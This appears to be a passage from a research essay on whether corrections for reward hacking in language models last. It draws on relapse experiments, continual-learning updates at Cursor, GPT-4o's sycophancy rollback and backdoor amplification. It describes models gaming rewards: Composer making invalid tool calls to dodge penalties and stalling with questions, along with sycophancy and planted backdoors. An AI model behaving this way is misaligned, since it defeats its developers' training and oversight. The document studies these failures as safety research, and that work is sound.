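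A coding model could easily have a starting rate of 0.1% or 0.4%. Under these rules, this residual rate could account for the entire difference between 22 and 164 steps, so we could not infer from the fast relapse whether a disposition had survived.

Two other observations suggest that the residual rate is not the whole explanation. One is that hacking grew faster during the relapse than at the end of the original run, even though hacks were less common. In the original run, the hack rate rose from 25% at step 164 to about 40% at step 180, so the odds of hacking doubled in 16 steps. During the relapse, the odds doubled about every six and a half steps. If only prevalence mattered, growth should have been faster in the original run. The comparison is rough, because the step counts are approximate and growth slows as the hack rate nears its ceiling of 65%. After adjusting for the ceiling, hacking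 still grew about twice as fast in the relapse.

Beigi and colleagues also took 200 saved versions of the model from before sustained hacking began, grouped them by current hack rate and probe score, and looked at how much each group hacked 20 steps later.

| Hack rate now | Low probe score | Middle probe score | High probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
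| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Versions that hacked equally often before this training could hack at very different rates after it. Some of the difference may arise because each row covers a range of starting hack rates, with 0.2% and 4.8% both falling in the first row. But that alone can't explain the last row. Even if every low-scoring version there started at 15% and every high-scoring version at 30%, the odds of hacking would have grown by a factor of 1.9 for the low scorers and 4.0 for the high scorers.

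The corrected model belongs in the top right cell because its hack rate is 3% and its probe score is above 0.7. Uncorrected versions in that cell reached a hack rate of 37% within 20 steps, so the corrected model's relapse to 25% in 22 steps is not unusual. At step 142 of the original run, the model was also 22 steps from the threshold. In terms of how quickly it learns to hack, 80 steps of gold reward seem to have returned the model to roughly step 142 rather than to the beginning.

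### What the correction may have left

Skill at hacking is the most likely thing to have survived. *Physics of RL*, an essay about why some patterns of reasoning become common during RL, separates how often a model uses a strategy from how well the strategy works when used. In the essay's mathematical model, training changes each skill in proportion to how often the AI practices it.

This would explain why the probe score hardly moved in the reward switch. Once the gold reward had cut hacking to 3%, few hacks remained for training to penalize. The penalties made the model choose hacking less often without making it worse at hacking. When the hackable tests came back, its rare attempts would have worked more often than those of a model that hadn't learned to hack. Attempts that usually succeed have a larger average advantage, so selection would be stronger, as the growth rates suggest.

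Beigi and colleagues also found signs that the understanding measured by the probe contributes to hacking. They identified a direction in the model's activations for each of the three kinds of understanding by comparing questions it answered well with questions it answered badly. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But the model also failed more problems in ordinary ways, so the intervention affected more than hacking.

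This evidence gives some support to the indirect reading, but skill at hacking is not the same as a disposition to hack. In a comparison of models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest final probe score, 0.82, but hacked 48% of the time, less often than Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, which scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time.

Not every internal sign of hacking comes from training on flawed rewards. Wu and Tang used pairs of everyday sentences to find a direction in their models' activity that represents taking shortcuts. A random hack scored higher on this direction than a random answer that was not a hack 97% of the time. But the direction was almost identical in a model before RL, a model after ordinary RL and a model that had learned to hack. Finding it in a corrected model would therefore not be evidence that the correction had failed.

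The copy that received random rewards could help separate the explanations. Its hack rate of 4% to 7% was higher than that of the copy corrected with gold reward, but its probe score had fallen to about 0.15. If the residual rate determines the speed of relapse, this copy should reach a 25% hack rate after about 14 to 19 steps of training on hackable tests (with s = 0.108). If understanding matters more, it should take far longer, because uncorrected versions with a probe score near 0.15 needed more than 60 steps. Beigi and colleagues did not report training this copy on the hackable tests again. Even a slow relapse would need careful interpretation, because random rewards may damage a model in other ways.

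The experiment also lacks the control described earlier, a copy that never hacked but received a similar amount of RL with sound tests. The corrected model had received about 260 steps of RL on programming problems before it was trained on the hackable tests again, and that practice alone might have sped up its relapse.

A residual hack rate of 3% is not suspicious in itself either. Wu and Tang trained two models without access to the test function, then gave them access during evaluation. The models hacked 2.5% and 1.9% of the time. They were different models facing a different loophole, so these rates show only that a model can sometimes hack even if training never rewarded it for hacking.

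On the direct reading, a developer planning more RL on similar tests would put 22 steps into the one-round risk formula, whatever caused the fast relapse. But the cause affects how much a better correction should help. If the residual hack rate explains most of the speed, lowering it further should slow the relapse. If retained skill explains it, lowering the hack rate from 3% to 1% may barely change T.

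### Rebounds within a single run

Hacking can also fall and return without any correction, as it did when Wu and Tang let models edit their own tests. The models turned to honest attempts between about steps 10 and 25, then went back to hacking. This pattern appeared in five runs with different random seeds for each of two models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. A developer who checked for successful hacks around step 20 might have concluded that hacking was no longer a risk.

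Training selected against rewriting the tests while the rewrites failed, and for it once they succeeded. The scorer stayed the same throughout, so much of the change in selection strength came from the models getting better at hacking.

Wu and Tang suspected that the rebound also depended on how much reward the models could earn without hacking. In the first of two tests, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems without hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, still returned to hacking.

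Easier problems differ from hard ones in many ways, so the second test changed the amount of honest reward more directly. Each training step used 256 answers, and the researchers limited the number of correct ones that could influence the update to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to hacking.

This fits the idea that the advantage of a hack depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Suppose a hack always earns a reward of 1, and an honest attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.1 more on average. If they succeed 10% of the time, it earns 0.9 more. The same corrected model could therefore relapse much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, even if its residual rate and internals were the same in both cases.

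Relearning tests should therefore use problems about as hard as those in the planned training. A developer might measure a reassuringly large T on easy problems, then train the model on hard problems because it had mastered the easy ones. Changing the reward during training can also help. Wu and Tang reduced the reward for answers that scored high on the shortcut direction, which cut Phi-4-mini's final hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9%.

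### Training on many environments at once

All of these experiments used one kind of task, but developers often run RL on many environments together. *Physics of RL* uses its mathematical model to examine how this variety affects reward-seeking, which the essay defines roughly as habitually reasoning about how to obtain reward and then acting on that reasoning. A reward-seeking model need not hack, since honest work may be the best way to earn a high score. But if a loophole offers more reward, this reasoning can lead the model to look for it.

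In the essay's model, each answer uses either reward-seeking reasoning or task-specific skills. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it works better from the start or if the AI improves at it faster. When the AI trains on several environments, practice in one also strengthens the same reasoning in similar ones, though task-specific skills may transfer less. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to dominate, but enough variety could overcome a very low starting rate.

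If real training works this way, a developer who measures T in one environment could overestimate it. Suppose a correction makes reward-seeking so rare that reviving it would take 1,000 steps of training in the test environment. If later training includes fifty environments that each strengthen reward-seeking a little, it could return on the original coding tasks much sooner. The model might not need to hack those tasks during training for this to happen.

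This is still a hypothesis, and the essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task honestly does not help a model that reasons about reward. A commenter also objected that the essay's theoretical model ignores how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking depends on task-specific skill, training might develop that skill but never reasoning about reward, which would take extra learning. The essay proposes testing its predictions on model organisms, first in single environments and then in combinations of them. Developers could run the same test on corrected reward hackers by measuring T in one environment and then adding others, some with loopholes and some without.

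## Models that keep being updated after release

Many developers keep training their models for as long as people use them. This practice, called continual learning, involves training a model in successive stages while trying to preserve what it learned earlier. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes such updates as a standard part of deployed systems. According to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the behavior a developer wants can also change between updates, for example after someone discovers a new failure. A correction for reward hacking then has to survive a series of updates, each starting from the weights the previous one produced.

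Developers update their models at very different speeds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes much faster updates at the coding tool Cursor, whose model for suggesting a programmer's next edit handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

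### Reward hacking in a model trained on its users

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that reads a user's files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, producing billions of tokens.
2. Cursor's software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
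3. RL adjusts the model's weights.
4. The developers run the new version through a set of evaluations to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, they release it and start again.

In tests against an earlier version of Composer, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways.

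One exploit involved tool calls, the structured commands the model uses to open files or run programs. The developers discarded any example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the negative reward. A discarded example can't be reinforced directly, so the habit probably spread because training penalized failed honest attempts, which made everything else more probable, including invalid calls. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

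The other exploit is easier to understand from the simplified reward that Cursor gave for its edit-suggestion model. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing nothing when p is below 25%, as its developers intended. Composer had a similar but unintended incentive. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it faced no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many questions, so the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. The developers noticed the fall because they were monitoring that rate, and changed the reward to stabilize it.

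Neither exploit was a relapse after a correction, so we cannot get a value for T from this case. It does show that training after release can reward a model for hacking in a real product. Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to get away with when the model serves real users, because each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This holds only if somebody notices the attempt, and an individual user might find one more question from the model reasonable. The pattern became visible only in a statistic about many users.

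Users are even less likely to report a hack they enjoy. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's evaluations had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The rollout began on a Thursday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and a full rollback began on Monday and took about a day. A model updated every five hours could have had 14 updates in the three days from Thursday to Sunday.

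### How the risk accumulates

The one-round risk formula gives the chance that a single update brings the hack back unnoticed. If that chance is r for every update, and the updates are independent, the chance of at least one unnoticed return in n updates is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With r = 10%, the chance reaches 65% after ten updates. Even a tiny r matters at Composer's pace. If r is 0.1%, the chance passes 50% after 693 updates, which takes less than five months at one update every five hours.

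Updates are not really independent, because each one starts from the weights of the last, so a partial return of hacking can compound if it goes unnoticed. Suppose a corrected model has a hack rate of 0.1%, and every update includes ten steps of RL that favor the hack, with a constant selection strength of 0.1. Under the selection formula for RL, each update then multiplies the odds of hacking by about 2.7.

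| Updates since the correction | Hack rate | Expected hacks in a check of 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 4 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 10 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 26 |
| 6 | 28.8% | 58 |

A relearning test at release would have shown that the model needed 58 steps to reach 25%. A developer who compared that figure with the ten steps in one update would have thought the correction safe. The right comparison is between the 58 steps and all the training since the last correction that has favored the hack, minus whatever other training has undone.

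A habit can also pass from one model to the next through training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses, but the habit spread beyond it. Developers then reused some of the models' answers as examples for SFT. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

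Catching a problem can make later rounds safer. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process after the GPT-4o rollback, and the goblin investigation produced new tools for auditing models. Cursor's repairs changed the reward for every later update. Each of these changes lowers r for the problem that prompted it, though perhaps not for the next problem.

The chance that reward hacking returns also depends on what each update teaches and the order of the updates. Research on this has measured whether models refuse harmful requests, so it applies to reward hacking only by analogy. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code. A combined score for refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding social bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026)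 trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. Across these orders, the models ended up complying with more harmful requests than they had originally, but the size of the increase varied, and much of that variation was associated with which task came last. Using a single value of r for every update would hide these differences.

### Unrelated training can remove bad behavior too

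Later training can increase the risk, but it can also gradually remove a bad habit. Researchers who build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, have found this inconvenient, because a correction that works on a model whose bad habit is easily removed may not work on other models.

One group planted 15 behaviors in a Llama model with eight billion weights, including speaking Spanish, insulting the user and mentioning cats in every answer. Each behavior had its own trigger in the prompt. The group then trained the model on pirate-style answers that another model had written to ordinary questions, none of which contained a trigger. The researchers also tracked the model's score on a set of math problems to check that the training was not simply ruining it.

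Training on pirate talk eliminated the misbehavior with little loss in math when the misbehavior came only from a fixed instruction in the prompt. Behaviors trained into a small set of added weights (LoRA) were also fragile, but those trained into all the weights lasted much better. In the most resistant model organisms, pirate training had reduced the bad behavior by only about 25% on average by the time the math score had dropped by 10%. The fragility was probably not just due to recent learning being easy to lose, because the same model kept most of the answers to a knowledge test when the researchers trained it on those answers and then on pirate talk.

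Unrelated reasoning examples had an even larger effect on the Qwen3-4B model that He and colleagues could not correct with GRPO alone. But in both experiments the models learned the bad behavior by imitation, and hacking learned through long RL on all of a model's weights may last longer. A flawed environment also keeps rewarding hacking, whereas the model gets no further reward for pirate talk.

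A simple model can combine return and decay. Let r be the chance that an update brings the hack back, and d the chance that an update removes it again without anyone having noticed. The probability that the model hacks after n updates is

r / (r + d) × [1 − (1 − r − d)^n]

With r = 10% and d = 30%, the tenth version has a 25% chance of hacking, and the chance that at least one of the ten versions hacks is 65%. On average, about two of the ten versions hack, compared with about four if the model never loses the habit once it returns. Decay therefore reduces the harm considerably without making hacking any less likely to return. It also makes hacking easier to miss, since a developer who checks only the tenth version will usually find none.

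### How a behavior's history affects its return

This simple model assumes that a habit that has faded is as unlikely to return as one the model never had. There is good evidence against that. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how a step of SFT changes b, the share of a model's outputs that show a given behavior. In the simplest case, the model produces a single token and training adjusts the score of each token separately. The change is then

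Δb = η · b(1 − b) · (drive + rebound)

drive = Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ)pᵢ

rebound = (1 − b) Σ cᵢ² − b Σ aᵢ²

Here η is the learning rate, and pᵢ is how often output i appears in the training data. aᵢ is output i's share of the model's outputs that show the behavior, and cᵢ is its share of the outputs that don't. The factor b(1 − b) has the same effect as p(1 − p) in the selection formula for RL.

The drive is large when the training data resembles the way the model already shows the behavior. For example, suppose two corrected models both hack 3% of the time, and both are then fine-tuned on examples of one particular hack. Before fine-tuning, that hack makes up 80% of the first model's hacks but only 20% of the second's. If both models' honest answers are varied enough to make Σ cᵢ² negligible, hacking initially grows about four times as fast in the first model.

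The rebound pushes against whichever kind of output is common, regardless of the training data. It pushes harder when those outputs are all alike, because a sum of squares is largest when one output dominates. This could explain why unrelated training erodes both planted misbehavior and corrections. It also implies that a correction based on one stock response should be easy to undo. Huang and colleagues found that models trained on a single fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety. The simplified formula can't predict where a behavior will settle, though, because with no drive and equally varied outputs on both sides, it pulls b toward 50%, whatever the model did originally.

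The researchers tested whether training history matters by training models on misaligned answers, then on good advice, then on misaligned answers again. They began the last stage from the point where the misalignment rate was within three percentage points of its original value. Misalignment came back within a few training steps, and it came back faster the longer the first stage had lasted. The same pattern appeared when they taught models to be safe, or to write positive or negative film reviews.

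Models that behaved normally again also kept a measurable trace of the misaligned training. In each of three runs, Gemma-2-2B went through 1,024 steps of this training and its behavior then fully recovered, but it still gave the tokens of the misaligned answers about 20% more probability than the original model did.

This supports the indirect reading, because the starting rates were closely matched and only the training histories differed. However, the first and last stages used the same kind of examples, so some of the speed could come from familiarity with the wording of those answers. The experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, on models with two to eight billion parameters.

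For a developer who keeps updating a model, the result is another reason to detect reward hacking quickly. If reward hacking behaves in the same way, a model that hacks through ten updates before anyone corrects it will relapse faster than one corrected after the first. The time taken to detect hacking then affects T after the next correction, as well as the harm done before it.

### Measuring a model that keeps changing

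A single relearning test at release can't measure the effects of later updates, so the developer needs to measure the hack rate on the same tasks after every update. Guo and colleagues built a comparable check for refusals. After each update, they tested the model on 200 harmful prompts, which took about five minutes. If its refusal rate had fallen more than 5% below the original model's, they ran 200 steps of corrective training and tested again. Three of the 15 updates required this correction. The checks and corrective training, together with limits on which directions in the weights each update could change, kept the combined safety score at 85.2.

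Their check compares each version with the original. If honesty declined by 1% per update, a 5% limit measured against the previous version would never trigger an alarm, even though honesty would have fallen by 18% after 20 updates. The same limit measured against the original would trigger an alarm on the sixth update.

Frequent updates also let the developer pool the checks. Checking 200 outputs from each update, with an update every five hours, adds up to 960 outputs a day. If none of them is a hack, the developer can rule out an average hacking rate above about 0.3% for that day, compared with 1.5% for a single check.

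The developer also needs many rounds of updates to estimate how often the hack returns and how often it fades. Composer's schedule allows more than 30 updates a week, but a developer with five updates a year would wait too long. That developer could put copies of the corrected model through several plausible sequences of updates, in different orders, and measure both the hack rate and T at each stage. T may shrink from one stage to the next while the hack rate stays low.

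Developers who repeatedly correct a model also need to check for side effects. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed examples of good refusals and helpful answers into every update of a Mistral model, compliance with harmful requests fell to an average of 51.1 points below the original level, but refusals on a set of difficult harmless requests rose by 53.4 points. Similarly, a constantly corrected coding model could have a very low hack rate because it has become too cautious to attempt hard problems.

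The developer has to know the detection interval in updates as well as in days. An evaluation that takes three days to produce a clear answer is quick for a model that changes every two months, but if the model changes every five hours, the answer applies to a version that is already 14 updates old.

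## Choosing a correction for reward hacking

Suppose a developer corrects a model in two different ways and measures the time T each version takes to relearn hacking. If the developer knows nothing else, the version with the larger T is the better choice on both the direct and indirect readings, because it is less likely to relapse before anyone notices and less likely to contain a surviving disposition to hack. The readings lead to different choices only when the developer knows something besides T, such as that nobody will train the model again, or that a model with no history of hacking learns to hack just as fast.

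### Four cases

A corrected model may relearn reward hacking quickly or slowly, and it may or may not still have a disposition to hack. The table shows what a developer would do on each reading if they somehow knew both facts.

| The corrected model | On the direct reading | On the indirect reading |
|---|---|---|
| Relearns fast, and a disposition survived | Restrict later training, check more often or find a more durable correction | Keep correcting, even if nobody will train the model again |
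| Relearns fast, but no disposition survived | The same as above | Stop correcting |
| Relearns slowly, but a disposition survived | Stop correcting | Keep correcting, and look for inputs that trigger hacking |
| Relearns slowly, and no disposition survived | Stop correcting | Stop correcting |

The direct column depends only on speed and the indirect column only on the disposition, so the readings conflict in the two middle rows.

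If a model relearns reward hacking quickly even though no disposition to hack survived the correction, it probably knows how to hack but has little inclination to. Models with similar skill can differ a lot in inclination. After fine-tuning on coding exploits, the Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS models that EleutherAI compared each found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to, but GPT-OSS used exploits far more often when nobody asked. A skilled but uninclined model needs no more correction on the indirect reading, though on the direct reading it is as risky as any other model with the same T. Since there is no disposition to remove, the developer would probably do better to change the later training than to keep correcting the model.

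If a model relearns reward hacking slowly, a developer may conclude that its disposition to hack is gone. If the disposition survived, the developer will stop correcting it too early. The model may still hack on rare inputs, and the developer can't detect this from slow relearning on ordinary ones.

The table also simplifies dispositions. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to hack through RL on a large set of coding environments. They learned many hacks and acquired "some light drive" to prefer them to honest attempts, but generalized very little beyond seeking reward where it was fairly easy to get. If this is typical, a correction might remove some habits and leave others, and the developer would need to measure T separately for several kinds of task.

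### Training against the relearning test

The direct and indirect readings differ most on corrections that developers design to slow relearning. A developer might correct a model, retrain a copy on hacks for 50 steps, and keep adjusting the correction until the copy no longer relearns to hack. On the direct reading, this is a success if the improvement carries over to real training, but on the indirect reading, the test is no longer reliable because the developer tuned the correction to pass it.

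The likelihood ratio explains why. In the earlier example, relearning was slow 10% of the time if a disposition survived and 90% of the time if it didn't, so slow relearning lowered the probability of survival from 50% to 10%. If the developer adjusts the correction so much that relearning is slow 80% of the time even when a disposition survives, slow relearning lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%, however large T has become.

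In the earlier example of a two-weight network, replacing the weights 10 and 0.1 with 1 and 1 increases T without changing anything else. If a correction had the same effect on a reward hacker, relearning could become about fifty times slower even though the model had lost nothing it had learned.

That would still help a customer who fine-tuned the model at the usual learning rate, because hacking would take about fifty times as many steps to return. Someone who raised the learning rate fiftyfold could bring the hacking back as fast as before. Training against the test therefore lowers risk when the developer controls the settings of later training or can predict them well, but it offers much less protection once the weights are public.

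A developer can also weaken the test by accident, by choosing the correction with the highest measured T. Suppose ten corrections all have a true T of 100 steps, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 25 steps. The highest of the ten measurements will average about 138 steps. The developer should therefore measure the chosen correction again before relying on its score.

Another precaution is to save one relearning test for the end, but that test has to differ in more than a few details from the ones used to choose the correction. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes a similar problem with language models that judge whether an answer is a hack. When researchers trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. A correction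 that slows relearning on one test may likewise slow it on similar tests but not under a different kind of training.

### Four decisions

The relearning test should depend on what the developer plans to do with the model. The percentages in this table are examples, and a developer who expects more harm from hacking should choose lower ones.

| Decision | Comparison model | Training data for the test | When to stop the test |
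|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping fixed weights | A copy from before the hacking, given the same amount of RL with sound tests | The original hackable problems, then problems with other loopholes | When the comparison model reaches a 25% hack rate |
| Opening a fine-tuning service | The model that customers can already fine-tune | Typical customer data, honest answers in the format of the old hacks, and data with a few hacks mixed in | At a 10% hack rate, or at the largest job the service allows |
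| Releasing the weights | The best public model that people could train instead | Examples of hacks, and unrelated data, each at many learning rates | When the comparison model reaches a 25% hack rate |
| Starting another RL run | The version saved before the hacking | A sample of the planned environments, with some known loopholes left open | At a 10% hack rate, or after one detection interval |

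If nobody will train the corrected model again, the risk of it relearning reward hacking doesn't apply, and fast relearning matters only as possible evidence that some hacking remains hidden. If the corrected model relapses in 20 training steps and the comparison model takes 500, the developer has a reason to search harder for hidden hacking before shipping.

Searching the frozen model for hacks may be a better use of the budget than RL. Sixty steps of RL with 512 outputs per step produce about 30,000 outputs. If the developer instead collects 30,000 outputs from the frozen model on varied and unusual inputs and finds no hacks, this rules out a hack rate above about 0.01% on inputs of that kind, with 95% confidence.

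The direct reading works well for a fine-tuning service, because the provider can cap the job size and learning rate and test the model at those limits. In batches of 128, a limit of 5,000 examples allows about 39 steps. If a model takes 60 steps to relearn reward hacking (T = 60), the correction would last through one such job but perhaps not two in a row, so the provider has to count all the training since the correction.

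The provider can also run its own check for hacking on every finished model without reading the customer's data, which makes the detection interval one job long. Comparing the corrected model with the existing one shows whether customers would be worse off after the switch.

**Releasing the weights.** The direct reading applies here too, but the detection interval has no upper limit because nobody will check most copies. Someone who wants a hacking model can train almost any public model to hack, so the corrected model's ability to relapse is not by itself a reason to withhold it. A developer should be more concerned if ordinary fine-tuning makes this model hack sooner than it does other public models.

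The indirect reading matters more when a developer releases a model's weights than when it runs a fine-tuning service. A developer that discovers a hidden trigger can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. A developer releasing weights should therefore also run the tests for fixed weights.

If the model will go through another RL run, the direct reading is most useful, because the developer knows what the training will be and decides how often to check. A low rate of reward hacking after the correction is not enough reassurance. Zhang (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that behavior planted during SFT appeared in at most 0.2% of cases afterward, but in between 40% and 98% after ordinary RL.

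Later training can also weaken bad behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on documents about misbehaving AIs. The model became less aligned in situations resembling the documents, but this misalignment tended to disappear after training on reasoning. Running a short trial of the planned RL, on problems as hard as the real ones, is therefore safer than relying on a general rule about whether RL strengthens or weakens earlier behavior.

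### Replacing hacks with honest answers

Few studies of corrections have measured how quickly reward hacking returns, so developers often have to choose with incomplete evidence. The simplest method is to change the training examples. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, deleting 151 of 605 demonstrations of hacking from a model's training data did not change how much it hacked. Replacing them with honest answers to the same prompts lowered the hacking score by 21 points compared with deletion, from about 63 to 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 20.9, so the replacements undid about half of the effect of the hacks.

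Deletion left 454 hacks in the data with nothing to counteract them, while replacement also taught the model how to do such tasks honestly. Honest answers to other prompts worked about as well as replacement, lowering the hacking score by 22.2 points compared with deletion. After deletion, 71% of answers scored at least 50 for hacking, compared with 39% after training with honest answers to the same prompts and 36% with honest answers to different ones.

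The result has some weaknesses. It is an average of only three training runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the 21-point reduction is 7.9 to 34 points. The experiment's plan required a reduction of 21.3 points, and the result fell 0.34 points short, so the paper counts it as unresolved. The test tasks also came from the same 34 templates as the training tasks.

Deleting examples of hacking can work if the developer finds enough of them. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that filters hacked answers out of a model's own outputs before fine-tuning on the rest. Without any safeguard, hacking cut a small Qwen model's true accuracy on math problems to 5.7%, compared with 48.4% for a model trained without loopholes. Filtering reduced the hacking and improved true performance. Success may depend mainly on how many hacks remain, since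 removing only a quarter of them still leaves a model plenty to learn from.

An unwanted trait can survive the removal of the prompts that seem to cause it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied two traits of a Gemini model, confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, taking the answers from a different teacher model removed the traits, but dropping the prompts did not. When a developer knows which examples are bad, replacing their answers therefore looks like a better default than dropping the examples.

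Training on honest answers can also repair a model after it has learned bad behavior, at least in a related case. *Correct, Don't Delete* describes a model that gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Another 107 training steps on corrected advice lowered that rate to 2.4%, and training on correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%. The same number of steps on ordinary chat lowered it only to 14.9%.

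None of these experiments with honest replacements tested relearning, so it is unknown whether the paper's repair would survive further training. For a developer planning another RL run, the 21-point reduction measures how much less the model hacks at the start, but not how long the improvement will last.

### Higher learning rates

A correction can also fail because its learning rate is too low. One group of researchers investigated this with model organisms, mostly built from a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. In one experiment, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. The researchers trained the model on answers about elephants, using only prompts with the flag at 0, then checked whether it also stopped mentioning cats when the flag was 1. This is similar to correcting hacks on one kind of problem and hoping the model stops hacking on others.

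In these experiments, cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten often meant that training needed far more than the usually expected increase of about ten times as many steps. A behavior that high-rate training removed could remain even after 40 times as many steps at a tenth of the rate. A developer who gives up on a correction after a long run at a normal learning rate may therefore not have tested it adequately.

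In one experiment, the researchers taught reward hacking instead of correcting it. They trained a smaller Qwen model on hacks in response to prompts that asked for them, then tested it on prompts that asked it not to hack. Hacking spread more to those prompts at the higher learning rate. High learning rates appear to spread whatever the training teaches, so they can make a correction broader but also a customer's accidental hacks more damaging.

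Training at a high learning rate often damaged the models' other abilities too. A little training on good answers, sometimes only about 40 of them, often restored most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the removed behavior. This was in effect a very short test of benign fine-tuning. The researchers did not retrain the models on the removed behavior, so the results don't show whether corrections at high learning rates have a larger T. In the least consistent experiment, the number of steps needed varied nearly fourfold between repeated runs, which is another reason to run any relearning test several times.

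### RL on beneficial traits

A developer could also try to strengthen good behavior in general instead of training against particular hacks. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) described 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model combined these with 12 subject areas to generate difficult conversations, each with criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user wants to update hundreds of working robots just to brighten their lights before an important visit. A good response proposes the lowest-risk plan and explains what could still go wrong.

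These conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and ordinary tasks made up the rest. A baseline model received the same amount of RL on ordinary tasks alone. The model with trait training scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

Some of those evaluations measured reward hacking. In a separate experiment, the researchers drew the 5% only from conversations about health, and the model still hacked less on coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. Its score for avoiding hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The kind of reward also seems to matter, because rewarding general helpfulness in the multi-subject conversations produced no significant improvement on ten evaluations.

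To test durability, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had received the trait training, and the other had received no RL. The table shows how far their scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Fall without any RL | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
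| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first two evaluations measure health advice, which the fine-tuning targeted. Trait training protected those scores only a little. It did far more to stop the damage from spreading to other behavior. By analogy, it may do little to prevent a model from relearning hacks that a customer teaches it directly, but it could limit the wider misbehavior that sometimes follows.

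This was harmful retraining but not a full relearning test. The researchers compared scores before and after fine-tuning, but didn't measure how many steps it took to reach a threshold. Neither model had learned to hack and then been corrected. The comparison also can't separate the effect of trait training from that of RL in general. As Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, a long run of ordinary RL might have made the model just as resistant.

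If a model's weights stay fixed, a test with harmful prompts is more relevant and has a better baseline. When the researchers told each model to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the baseline, which had the same amount of RL, and from 0.455 to 0.336 for the trait-trained model. Both models still responded similarly to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so trait training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

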